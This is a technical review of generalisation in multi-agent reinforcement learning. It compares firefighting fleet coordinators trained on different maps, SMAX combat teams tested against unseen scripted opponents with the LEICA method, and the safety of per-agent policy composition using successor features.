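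Testing both policies on the same fires makes small differences easier to detect. If a fire starts near the edge of the map in a strong wind and escapes whatever the fleet does, it lowers both policies' scores by about the same amount and has little effect on the difference between them. A paired t-test checks whether the average of the 1,000 differences is further from zero than chance variation between fires would explain. Testing many pairs of policies makes it more likely that one difference will look significant by chance. To allow for this, Çetinkaya and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which raises the p-values according to the number of tests.

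They also calculated regret. If m(a, c) is the mean effectiveness of policy a in scenario c, its regret there is

R(a, c) = max m(a′, c) − m(a, c)

where the maximum is over the five policies in the comparison. Zero regret means only that none of the other four did better. In the Pyrenees the best policy averaged 0.018, and most fires still escaped.

### Transfer in one direction

The table gives the share of fires that stayed within the map and the mean effectiveness.

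| Policy | Contained in Palisades | Contained in the Pyrenees | Mean M in Palisades | Mean M in the Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades coordinator | 98.1% | 6.2% | 0.972 | −0.113 |
| Pyrenees coordinator | 95.5% | 15.5% | 0.943 | 0.017 |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% | 0.860 | −0.122 |
| Heuristic | 87.4% | 7.5% | 0.853 | −0.088 |

The coordinator trained on the Palisades map let 1.9% of fires escape there, compared with 12.1% under random tactics. In the Pyrenees, its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of random tactics. The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees map contained nearly three times as many fires there as random tactics did, and it kept most of its advantage when it moved to Palisades. The two coordinators' scores differed by 0.131 in the Pyrenees. The penalty for additional escapes accounts for 0.093 of that difference, and damage accounts for the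 rest.

The paper's text and its table of paired tests disagree on two points. The text describes the gap between the two coordinators in Palisades as non-significant, but the table gives a difference of 0.0288 (p = 0.0012). The text also describes the Palisades coordinator and the heuristic as equal in the Pyrenees, but in the table the heuristic is ahead by 0.0253 (p = 0.0072). The table is more reliable, since its confidence intervals exclude zero in both cases. So the Pyrenees coordinator did worse in Palisades than the coordinator trained there, and the Palisades coordinator did worse in the Pyrenees than the fixed-rule heuristic.

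Averaging over the two maps would hide that failure. The Palisades coordinator has a higher average than the heuristic (0.429 versus 0.382), but a fire service in the Pyrenees would have done better with the heuristic.

### Training on both maps, together or in turn

The coordinator trained on both maps scored 0.973 in Palisades and 0.018 in the Pyrenees. It matched each specialist on the specialist's own map, although it had done only about half of its training there. It had also gone through the same amount of optimisation as the Palisades coordinator, which suggests that the Palisades coordinator failed because its training left out the relevant situations, not because of optimisation itself. More training in Palisades would probably not have helped, as that coordinator had stopped improving there after about 50,000 missions.

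A more direct test would be to save copies of the Palisades coordinator throughout its training and run them all in the Pyrenees. If optimisation itself damages transfer, the early copies should do better there than the late ones.

Mixing the maps during training mattered as much as including both. Çetinkaya and colleagues also trained two coordinators on Palisades and then on the Pyrenees, with the same total budget.

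| Training missions | Palisades | Pyrenees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 Palisades, then 75,000 Pyrenees | 0.941 | −0.006 | 0.467 |
| 25,000 Palisades, then 125,000 Pyrenees | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.482 |
| Both maps throughout | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
| Pyrenees only, for comparison | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.480 |

After 75,000 training missions in Palisades and then 75,000 in the Pyrenees, the coordinator did no better in Palisades than one that had never trained there. It had very probably learned the Palisades map and then forgotten it. On these figures, it kept almost nothing from its Palisades training, although Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the forgetting was partial.

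Forgetting of this kind also occurs in a much simpler task. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a car in spaces at four different angles. When a PPO agent moved from perpendicular to diagonal spaces, its success in perpendicular ones collapsed. When Nolle and colleagues instead chose the angle at random for each episode, with the same total number of steps, the agents did about as well as agents trained on one angle alone. The network could therefore learn all four skills, and training on the angles one after another caused the forgetting.

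PPO discards its data after each update, so once training on the old task stops, nothing preserves the old behaviour. SAC, which stores and reuses past experience, kept its skill at perpendicular parking until new samples began to replace the old ones in storage. Training on both maps throughout has an effect similar to storing past experience, because every update includes data from each map.

The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 150,000 missions, which complicates the firefighting comparison. If the same schedule applied to the sequential runs, the average learning rate over the second 75,000 missions was a third of that over the first 75,000. The lower rate may partly explain the weak result in the Pyrenees, but it cannot explain the loss in Palisades, because smaller updates should have slowed the forgetting.

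### A map that no coordinator had seen

The joint coordinator had trained on both maps in the main comparison, so those results are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. Çetinkaya and colleagues therefore held out a third scenario, the Aegean island of Salamis, which is harder than Palisades and easier than the Pyrenees. The joint coordinator scored 0.824 there, the Pyrenees coordinator 0.785, the heuristic 0.588, random tactics 0.420 and the Palisades coordinator 0.381.

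By the same formula, regret in Salamis is 0.039 for the Pyrenees coordinator and 0.443 for the Palisades coordinator. A policy that has learned nothing useful about a new map should do about as well as random orders. The Palisades coordinator did slightly worse than that, so some of what it had learned may have been harmful. *Gym-V* (2026) reports similar harm in AI models trained on visual puzzles and games. When training on one category hurt performance on another the most, the models had often learned a default strategy that was right for the first but wrong for the second.

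### One starting point, and worse weather

A coordinator could also perform poorly on the map it was trained on. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on those fires and −0.069 when the starting point varied.

Narrow training accounts for only part of the drop of almost a full point, because the varied fires are harder for every policy. The ordinary Pyrenees coordinator also did well on the fixed fire but scored only 0.017 on the varied ones, so training on one starting point lowered the score on varied fires by about 0.086. Although it had trained on only one fire, the fixed-start coordinator still beat the heuristic, random tactics and the Palisades coordinator, which had trained on many thousands of fires on a different map.

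A study that trains and tests a team on the same fire cannot show how the team would cope with a fire that started elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2025), a coordinator directed two water-carrying aircraft against a Palisades fire with a fixed starting point. It averaged 0.911 over the last 1,000 of its 3,000 training missions, compared with 0.755 for random tactics, which shows that it learned to fight a fire from that starting point.

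The weather tests raise the same measurement problem. For the adverse variant, Çetinkaya and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 °C, lowered humidity by ten percentage points and increased the wind by 20%. In Palisades, the scores of all three coordinators fell by about 0.6, to between 0.326 and 0.380. Random tactics fell even further, from 0.860 to 0.116, and narrow training cannot explain that drop because they involve no training. A fall in a policy's own score can therefore reflect harder conditions as well as brittleness. Its lead over a baseline in the same conditions is more informative, and the joint coordinator's lead over the better baseline grew from 0.113 to 0.232.

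That lead is a limited measure because coordination made the most difference when fires were neither easy to control nor too much for the fleet. In mild weather, every policy scored at least 0.995 in Palisades, which left almost no room for better coordination to improve the result. In the Pyrenees, adverse weather cut the lead from 0.106 to 0.039 because the fleet was too small for most of the fires.

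### Why transfer ran from hard to easy

Çetinkaya and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how difficult the fires are to contain in each region. Random tactics contain nearly nine in ten Palisades fires, so training there seldom penalises a poor choice, and many different policies score almost equally well. In the Pyrenees, they argue, containment depends on the tactics, so the coordinator has to learn tactics that also work elsewhere.

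Their results only partly support this explanation. Training raised containment by 10.2 percentage points over random tactics in Palisades and by 10.0 in the Pyrenees. By this rough measure, better tactics changed the outcome about equally often on both maps.

The weather tests offer a better check because they produced two sets of similarly difficult fires on different maps. Random tactics scored 0.116 in Palisades in adverse weather and 0.175 in the Pyrenees in mild weather. The Palisades coordinator beat them by 0.230 in Palisades but by only 0.021 in the Pyrenees, while the Pyrenees coordinator beat them by 0.210 and 0.184 respectively. The Palisades coordinator had learned tactics that suited one place. It could handle hard fires there, so the difficulty of the new fires alone does not explain its failure.

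The coordinator can easily acquire such a habit because its inputs include the map coordinates of the starting point, the fire and every aircraft. A network can learn to link an order to a location without learning why the order works there. Training on the harder map may have discouraged this shortcut, but two training maps are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of differences in terrain, water and wind.

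Asymmetric transfer is common in other kinds of training, but difficulty is not always the reason. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models in six social settings and tested each model in all of them. Two of the settings, Craigslist and Marketplace, involved bargaining over prices. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, while training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. According to the paper, transfer depends on which skill the training builds and on the setting where the model is then tested.

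*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (Shin and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) comes closer to the question of difficulty, though it studies supervised learning on puzzles and sequences. When models were trained on one level of difficulty and then another, moving from hard to easy often brought a larger gain than moving from easy to hard. Yet when training was spread over all levels, starting with the hard ones gave worse results on the hardest level in 92 of 99 conditions. Hard examples can therefore transfer well and still be a bad place to start. Starting with the hardest task was also a problem for the parking agents, which did worse on the easier tasks that followed when they began with parallel parking, the hardest of the four.

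On some other tasks, agents do better after easier training. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) altered PacMan, Pong and Breakout so that moves sometimes had unexpected results. In several versions, agents that had trained without this noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents that had trained with it. The noise-trained agents scored higher mainly where the others had not explored the same combinations of situation and action. Picking the hardest map would have worked for the firefighting fleet, but it is not a safe general rule, so an engineer choosing training scenarios for a fleet should first look at which situations each one contains.

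### One coordinator, one label and one training run

A single network sees the whole map and issues orders to all ten aircraft, which makes this a single-agent learning problem with a very large set of actions. That removes two possible causes of brittleness in teams. There are no separately learned conventions that a new situation could break, and no aircraft has to notice a change before its teammates do. The Palisades coordinator still failed. Lee and colleagues proposed a central coordinator as a way for a team to realign after a change, but the firefighting results show the limits of that remedy, because direct contact with every aircraft is of little use if the coordinator has learned the wrong orders.

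*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) models a decentralised version of the problem as a Dec-POMDP, in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 by 64 grid. Each agent sees the 21 by 21 cells around it and a coarse summary of the fire, but not its teammates' positions. With a shared reward, no agent can tell whether its own action helped. Rewarding each agent instead for the burning that its own action prevented lowered the burn score from 26.6% to 20.9%. Learning to coordinate was a large part of the task, even though the test fires came from the same scenario as the training fires.

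Çetinkaya and colleagues also assume perfect information, meaning that reports are accurate and immediate and aircraft always obey. The information is still incomplete, because the new coordinator sees only the aircraft's positions, while their earlier one could see how much fuel each aircraft had left and whether it was carrying water. They measured robustness to new scenarios but did not disable aircraft or airports mid-mission, so the results do not cover resilience.

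The scenario label is a more serious problem for the transfer test. Three of the coordinator's inputs identify the scenario, with the current scenario's input set to 1 and the other two set to 0. When a coordinator trains only on Palisades, the Pyrenees input is always 0, so training never adjusts the weights attached to it. In the Pyrenees that input becomes 1, and the untrained weights start to affect the orders. The label, rather than the fire, may therefore cause part of the Palisades coordinator's failure. It probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because the Pyrenees coordinator faced the same disturbance in Palisades and lost little. Retraining the coordinators without the label would show how much it contributes.

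The label helps the joint coordinator because it lets one network behave differently on each map. The joint coordinator matched both specialists, which shows that one network can handle two scenarios when the label identifies the current one. The Salamis result is better evidence of robustness because no coordinator had trained with fires there.

The heuristic represents human expertise poorly. It never changes its orders, and in Palisades it scored slightly below random tactics. The *SoSID Toolkit Manual* (Kalliatakis, Naeem and Cigal, 2025) describes a DLR wildfire toolkit whose tactics have the same three parts. The toolkit can already switch an aircraft to another tactic when a set condition is met, such as a time of day. Adding a few such rules to the heuristic would make it a fairer baseline for the trained coordinators.

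The largest gap in the evidence is that each coordinator comes from a single training run. PPO starts from random weights and learns from random fires, so a second run would produce a different policy. The p-values account only for variation between fires, so they show that this particular Palisades coordinator is worse in the Pyrenees than this Pyrenees coordinator, but not that Palisades training usually has that result. Running more test fires would not show this either.

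Moghaddasi's experiment shows how much results can vary between runs. He trained each method eight times and compared the runs in pairs. With one method, which used a learned estimate of each agent's contribution, four of the eight runs ended with policies that had stopped learning, so a single run could have given either outcome. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of safety tasks for reinforcement learning, the average confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, and a later check with 20 runs showed that their interval was too narrow.

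In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) calculated that about ten pairs of training runs were enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in success on a small grid task. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so if firefighting coordinators varied as much from run to run, detecting the 2.6-point gap in Palisades containment would take about 150 pairs. They may well vary less, since almost every policy does well in Palisades, but one run of each is not enough to tell.

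Relying on single training runs matters most for the small differences. Averaged over both maps, the joint coordinator beat the Pyrenees coordinator by 0.015 (p = 0.033), and another pair of runs could easily reverse that order. The gap of 0.443 in Salamis between the joint and Palisades coordinators is much less likely to be due to chance in training. Even so, a single run shows only that training on a forgiving map can produce a coordinator this brittle, not how often it does.

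## Combat-simulation teams facing opponents they had not met

Unlike the firefighting aircraft, which all took orders from one coordinator, each unit in a combat simulation usually chooses its own actions from what it can see. The opponent is a natural thing to change when testing these teams. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained teams against one set of opponents and tested them against another. The group, from KAIST and UNIST in South Korea, also proposed LEICA, a training method that raised win rates against both sets.

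### Scripted opponents

The battles take place in SMAX, a simplified imitation of combat in the strategy game StarCraft II. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMAX, which runs on graphics processors to make training much faster. Each unit can move in four directions, stop, or shoot at a chosen enemy. It observes the health, position, type, last action and weapon cooldown of every unit within sight. Half of the total reward is for damaging the enemy and half for winning.

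A script controls the enemy. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that in SMAC, SMAX's predecessor, this script gives enemy units a single order, to advance towards a fixed point and attack, which never changes during a battle. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that teams learn to exploit this. Some enemy units get stuck at the team's starting point, so the team hides and then kills them one at a time.

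Deng and colleagues took teams that had trained against this default script for ten million steps and tested them against a mixture of new scripts. Teams trained with QMIX won no battles on 12 of 23 maps. Teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO whose value estimate uses the full state during training, won none on 13.

A second experiment suggests that the teams probably lost because their training was too narrow, not because the new scripts were harder to beat. QMIX teams that trained against the mixture for ten million steps won 99% of battles on the map MMM and 96% on so_many_baneling. QMIX teams trained on the default script for the same number of steps had won none on either map. On a third map, where two marines fight one zealot, neither kind of team ever won, so the new scripts were too hard there.

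The exceptions resemble the firefighting result, in which training on harder fires transferred better. With three stalkers, MAPPO's win rate against the new scripts rose from 41% against three zealots to 45% against four and 54% against five. Zealots must get close to do damage, while stalkers shoot from a distance. Deng and colleagues suggest that plain aggression is enough to beat three zealots in training, but that larger groups force the stalkers to learn to alternate between retreating and shooting, which also works against other scripts.

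### A split over tactics and starting distance

Kim and colleagues varied the SMAX script along five settings:

- whether the enemy shoots at all;
- whether it shoots at the closest unit, the weakest or a random one;
- whether it persists with a target;
- whether it moves towards the centre of the map, towards the team or at random;
- whether its movement target is the closest unit, the weakest or a random one.

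These settings give 63 scripts. Each can start at one of three distances from the team, about 15, 21 or 28 units on a map 32 units wide, which makes 189 regimes. The small test used 3 regimes for training and held out 3, the medium test used 10 and held out 5, and the large test used 30 and held out 10.

The teams were outnumbered on all five maps, from ten marines against eleven to three stalkers against six zealots. Teams trained with MAPPO or QMIX against a single opponent beat it almost every time, but their win rates fell sharply when Kim and colleagues changed its tactics. Even after training on ten regimes, teams using either method won somewhat under 60% of battles against opponents they had met and under 20% against the held-out ones. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over eight training runs on each map.

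| Method | Small: seen / unseen | Medium: seen / unseen | Large: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 |
| MAPPO with context inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 |
| LEICA, state divided by hand | 92.2 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 56.5 | 69.7 / 45.9 |

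### Why recognising the opponent is not enough

One remedy is to let each agent work out which opponent it faces. In "MAPPO with context inference", a network compresses the agent's history into a short list of numbers, called the context, which the policy takes as an extra input. This helped noticeably in the small test, but in the large one it added only one percentage point against unseen opponents.

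Even against opponents from its own training set, the medium-scale team gained less than three points. An agent that recognises its situation still has to learn what to do in it. It learns this from a reward shared by the whole team, which may arrive many steps after the decisive move. If a unit's retreat draws the enemy into a bad position, for example, the reward comes only when someone shoots the enemy. None of the variants in the comparison received the true settings of the opponent's script. Giving a team those settings would show how much of the remaining loss comes from faulty recognition.

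Experiments with other opponents also suggest that the value of recognising an opponent varies. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained teams against opponents that had learned to play and then stopped learning. One version of each team adapted to the opponent it inferred, while the other used a single strategy against all opponents. On three StarCraft maps, the adaptive teams won 89%, 98% and 86% of battles against unseen opponents, and the single-strategy teams won 87%, 92% and 87%. The difference was larger in two football exercises, where the adaptive player scored 37 and 44 goals in 100 attempts and the single-strategy player scored 14 and 12. The adaptive player's network was nearly twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

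On one of those StarCraft maps, SLICR beat unseen opponents about 90% of the time, while LIAM, an older method that also infers the opponent's behaviour, rarely won. SLICR takes its rewards from a formal description of the task and excludes battles against opponents that act at random. Methods that model the opponent can therefore get very different results depending on what they learn from.

### Direct effects and later responses

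Kim and colleagues extend the Dec-POMDP by adding the regime, y, and dividing the state S into two parts. The direct part, Sᵈ, contains whatever the team's actions can change within one step. The response part, Sʳ, contains whatever the opponent or the surroundings mainly change. In SMAX, the hand-made division is:

- Sᵈ: the team's positions, its weapon cooldowns and the enemy's health;
- Sʳ: the enemy's positions, its weapon cooldowns and the team's health.

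Let A be the team's joint action and Y the outside influence on that step under regime y. In the ideal case, the next state has the probability

P(S′ | S, A, Y) = Pᵈ(Sᵈ′ | S, A) · Pʳ(Sʳ′ | S, Y)

The team's action appears only in the first factor, but the whole current state S appears in both. An action can therefore change Sᵈ now and, through that change, affect Sʳ one step later. Kim and colleagues call this mediated influence.

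In one example, three stalkers fight six zealots that attack the closest unit. A wounded stalker steps back, which changes its position, a part of Sᵈ. Another stalker is now the closest, so on the next step the zealots turn towards it, which changes their positions, a part of Sʳ. The wounded stalker stops losing health and can keep shooting, which lowers the enemy's health.

If the zealots attack the weakest unit instead, they follow the wounded stalker when it steps back. Deng and colleagues found that in battles between marines, a weak unit should retreat from an enemy that attacks the closest target, but should advance against one that attacks the weakest, drawing fire so that its teammates can shoot. QMIX and MAPPO teams learned to win nearly every battle within two million steps when the enemy always used the same targeting rule. When the enemy picked one of the two rules at random for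 each battle, QMIX won only 37% and MAPPO 39% after the same training.

### How LEICA works

LEICA adds a bonus to the team reward during training. An agent earns it for changing parts of the state that affect the opponent's later behaviour or the team's prospects.

LEICA first divides the state variables into two groups, Sᵈ and Sʳ. In the default version, a network learns to predict the next state during the first 10% of training. LEICA then replaces one agent's action in the network's input with a different action and measures how much the prediction for each state variable changes. It assigns the more sensitive variables to Sᵈ and the rest to Sʳ, and keeps this division until training ends.

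Each agent also infers two contexts from its own history. One helps predict Sᵈ from the current state and the agent's action, and the other helps predict Sʳ from the current state alone. Because each context has to support predictions at several moments in the same episode, it tends to capture information that stays constant, such as the opponent's tactics.

LEICA next gives every variable in Sᵈ two scores. The influence score, cʳ, measures how much the predicted response changes when that variable changes slightly. The value-sensitivity score, cᵛ, does the same for the team's estimated future reward. This second score is necessary because some actions affect the opponent without helping the team. After putting both scores on a common scale, LEICA combines them:

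c = α · cʳ + (1 − α) · cᵛ

It then converts c into positive weights w that add up to 1. The factor α starts at 1 and falls exponentially, because the estimate of future reward is unreliable early in training. On the map with three stalkers and six zealots, the weights were higher at first for the stalkers' positions and later for the zealots' health.

The last step gives each agent credit for its own action. Let D(a) be the predicted size of the change in each variable of Sᵈ if agent i takes action a. The bonus is

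w · [D(a) − average of D over the agent's current policy]

LEICA multiplies this by 0.03 and adds the result to the team reward. Subtracting the average means an agent earns a bonus only when it changes the weighted variables more than it usually would in that situation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stalker shoots 80% of the time and retreats 20% of the time. A retreat changes its position by one unit, and a shot changes the enemy's health by one unit. If the weights early in training are 0.7 for position and 0.3 for enemy health, retreating earns a bonus of 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32, while shooting earns −0.08. If the weights later swap, retreating earns −0.32 and shooting earns 0.08. In both cases the bonus averages zero over the stalker's current behaviour, so it only favours one action relative to the other.

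The formula ignores the direction of a change, so an agent gets the same bonus for charging forward as for retreating equally far. LEICA can make an agent try influential moves, but the agent still has to learn from the team reward which way to go. The weights are also averaged over all the opponents in a training batch, so they reflect what usually matters. The policy has to use the inferred context to adapt to a particular opponent.

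### What the bonus contributed

Averaged over all three scales, LEICA had a win rate of 78.2% against seen opponents, compared with 61.0% for MAPPO, and 59.5% against unseen ones, compared with 34.5%. Each figure for a scale is based on 40 runs, so this evidence is much firmer than the firefighting study's, which used a single run for each coordinator. In that study, training on both maps was enough to match the specialists, but here teams trained on a mixture still had far more to gain from a better learning signal.

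Kim and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method in the medium test, using the version with the hand-made division.

| Variant | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| No division of the state | 69.3 | 43.6 |
| Influence score only | 67.6 | 40.2 |
| Value-sensitivity score only | 65.7 | 37.1 |
| Contexts but no bonus | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| Bonus without subtracting the average | 29.2 | 17.0 |

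Keeping the contexts but removing the bonus halved the win rate against unseen opponents, which supports the claim that recognition is not enough. When the bonus was kept without the subtraction, the team did worse than plain MAPPO, which has no bonus, probably because agents could then earn it just by causing large changes.

The role of the influence score is less clear. Its weight α falls to 0.37 after 10% of training and to 0.05 after 30%. The default version adds no bonus until it has divided the state, so it misses the period when influence has the most weight. Yet in the medium test against unseen opponents, it did about as well as the hand-divided version, which adds the bonus from the start. Either a small influence weight is enough, or influence matters less than the drop to 37.1% suggests.

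LEICA's lead may also depend on the choice of maps. In the large test it beat QMIX by 10.4 points against unseen opponents, a significant difference on these five maps. When Kim and colleagues also allowed for variation between maps, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.6 to 24.7. LEICA beat SHAQ, another value-factorisation method, by 9.2 points on average, but a LEICA run beat a SHAQ run in only 51% of pairings. Worst-case training, in which an adversary perturbs the agents' actions, did worse than plain MAPPO at every scale.

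### Wind and a game of tag

Two smaller experiments tested LEICA outside SMAX. In MABrax, several agents each control some of a simulated robot's joints. Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the joints, the target speed and two properties of a wind that responds to the robot's movement. An action changes the robot's speed on the next step, and that speed changes the wind one step later. LEICA earned higher returns than MAPPO on all three robot tasks, in the four training regimes and the three held-out ones.

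The held-out regimes in MABrax are in one respect a stricter test than the held-out opponents in SMAX. Each MABrax regime has at least two settings outside the training range, such as a target speed of 1.4 when the highest in training was 1.2, whereas the SMAX opponents only recombine settings that the team had already met separately.

In MPE-Tag, predators chase prey and both sides learn at the same time. Replacing MAPPO predators with LEICA predators raised their return from 162.7 to 168.6 against MAPPO prey, and from 159.2 to 165.2 against LEICA prey. Replacing MAPPO prey with LEICA prey reduced their losses from 224.3 to 215.6 against MAPPO predators, and from 232.1 to 220.2 against LEICA predators. These gains of about 4–5% are small, and Kim and colleagues call the result preliminary.

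### Limits of the opponents and the split

The SMAX opponents react to the team but do not learn. A zealot that attacks the closest unit can be lured by the same retreat in every battle, whereas a learning opponent could stop chasing. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed built-in opponents make tests less varied, and has learning algorithms fight one another instead. Rafieioskouei and colleagues' opponents were more varied than a script, but they too had stopped learning by the time the team met them. It is also unclear whether winning on such maps requires much coordination.

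The division of the state is only approximate, since units collide and affect one another within a single step. Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters by moving randomly chosen variables to the wrong part. Misplacing 10% of the variables cut the win rate against unseen opponents from 56.5% to 39.1%, and misplacing 30% cut it only slightly further, to 37.0%. Most of the loss therefore came with the first 10%, although they describe the decline as gradual. The automatic division also did 12 points worse than the hand-made one in the large test. Small errors in the division can thus greatly reduce the win rate, and LEICA cannot correct them later in training. The influence score covers only one step ahead, so it can also miss effects that take several steps to appear.

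The designers chose both the family of opponents and which ones to hold out of training. Every held-out opponent differs from some training opponent in only one or two settings, so the tests provide little evidence about how teams would perform against tactics outside the family.

The split also mixes novelty with difficulty. In the medium test, all five held-out opponents shoot and none moves at random, whereas one of the ten training opponents never shoots and three move at random. Random behaviour makes an opponent easier to beat. When Kim and colleagues replaced 40% of the opponents' actions with random ones, MAPPO won over 90% of battles against both groups. In the small test, where every opponent shoots and starts at the same distance, MAPPO's win rate was only 9 points lower against unseen opponents than against seen ones, compared with 34 points lower in the medium test. Some of the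 larger drop is probably due to tougher opponents, and training a separate team directly on the held-out opponents would show how much. LEICA's lead over MAPPO is easier to interpret because both methods faced the same opponents.

In LEICA, each agent also infers the opponent's tactics alone. Stalkers in different parts of the map see different enemies and may reach different conclusions, and the method does not make them agree. In the example of two robots and a changed payoff, the team did worst when only one robot noticed the change. Letting the stalkers share their inferred contexts would show how many battles the team loses because its agents disagree.

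## Teams given a new goal after training

In the combat tests, the opponents changed but the goal was always to win. In a network of traffic signals, the roads and lights stay the same but the goal often changes, because priorities differ between rush hour and quiet periods, and between main roads and side streets. Retraining every signal for each new goal would take a lot of computation, so an alternative is to keep a library of trained policies and recombine them. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) examines whether teams can do this safely, meaning that the recombined policy never does worse than the best policy in the library. In its tests, every agent knows the new goal from the start and the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so no agent has to notice a change.

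### One agent with a library of policies

The method began with a single agent. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of measurable features:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

Here φ lists the features of the step, w lists each feature's weight, or how much it is worth, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A new goal is a new set of weights. One of the paper's examples is a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

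For each stored policy k, the agent learns the policy's successor features. These are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy k:

ψₖ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

The value of the policy under any goal is then ψₖ(s, a) · w. Suppose policy A is expected to yield eight chairs and one table, and policy B two chairs and six tables. If a chair sells for 3 and a table for 1, A is worth 25 and B is worth 12. If the prices swap, the agent can work out without new trials that A is now worth 11 and B is worth 20.

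The agent recombines its policies by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

π′(s) = argmaxₐ maxₖ ψₖ(s, a) · w

This can't do worse than any policy in the library. Suppose the best stored policy is worth 20 from the current state. Its next action is one of the candidates, so the action the agent picks is worth at least 20 if the agent follows some stored policy afterwards. In the next state the agent chooses again, which is at least as good as continuing with that stored policy. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent's behaviour as a whole is worth at least 20. The agent can also do better than every stored policy, because it can use one policy in some states and another elsewhere.

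Barreto and colleagues allow for errors. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, the agent falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ = 0.95. They also limit the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new goal:

loss ≤ 2(φₘₐₓd + ε)/(1 − γ)

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights in the library. With φₘₐₓ = 1, γ = 0.95, no errors and weights of length 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 4, when the highest possible return is 20. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on only four of 12 targets, and its performance on the other eight improved as well.

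### Why the argument fails for a team

The proof assumes that a single agent picks the whole action and that its surroundings respond to that action as they did when it learned its stored values. In a team, each agent picks only its own part of the joint action, and its teammates are part of its surroundings. It learned its stored values while its teammates followed their old policies, so those values may be wrong once the teammates recombine their policies too.

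Zhao and Li give each agent its own features and weights, and define the team's value as the sum of the agents' values. Every agent sees the full state. They compare two rules for using the library:

- Under synchronised switching, all the agents follow the stored joint policy with the highest team value in the current state.
- Under independent choice, each agent applies generalised policy improvement to its own values, whatever its teammates choose.

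They prove that synchronised switching is safe by induction on the number of steps left in the mission. With no steps left, all policies are worth the same. Suppose the rule is safe with t steps left. A team with t + 1 steps left takes the first step of the best stored policy, and from then on, by assumption, it does at least as well as if it had kept to that policy. Its total is therefore at least that policy's value. Letting the number of steps grow extends the result to missions without a fixed end.

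The proof holds no matter how strongly the agents affect one another, because the team only carries out joint actions it has already evaluated together. But the proof assumes that those evaluations are correct.

### A team that does worse by choosing separately

For independent choice, Zhao and Li construct a task in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 at each of two steps. An agent's reward depends on its own action and the current state, but the state at the second step depends on whether the agents' first choices matched. The table gives the rewards under the new goal.

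| Step | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second, after matching choices | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second, after different choices | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored policy, agent 1 first chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, and then both choose 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The only other stored policy earns 213.

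Under independent choice, agent 1 expects agent 2 to start with 1, as in the stored policies. Agent 1 therefore chooses 0, which should earn it 33 + 101 = 134, over 1, which should earn it 48 + 36 = 84. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to start with 0, so it also chooses 0, which should earn it 56 + 119 = 175, over 1, which should earn it 94 + 59 = 153.

Their choices now match, contrary to agent 1's prediction. At the second step, agent 1's best choice is 1 and agent 2's is 0. The team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268, which is 19 less than under the best stored policy, because agent 2 gains 22 but agent 1 loses 41.

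This result of 268 is higher than the second policy's 213, although Zhao and Li describe it as worse than every policy in the library. Their claim holds for a library that contains only the better policy, since both agents would make the same choices.

They attribute the failure to outdated values, because agent 1 expected 134 and received 93. The example also depends on each agent counting only its own reward. Agent 2's forecast of 175 was accurate, but it left out the reduction in agent 1's reward. If each agent had instead compared the team's total rewards, while still expecting its partner to follow the stored policy, agent 1 would have switched to 1, for an expected total of 297 instead of 287. Agent 2 would have kept to 1, since switching to 0 would have lowered the expected total to 244. The team would then have earned 321, the most the task allows.

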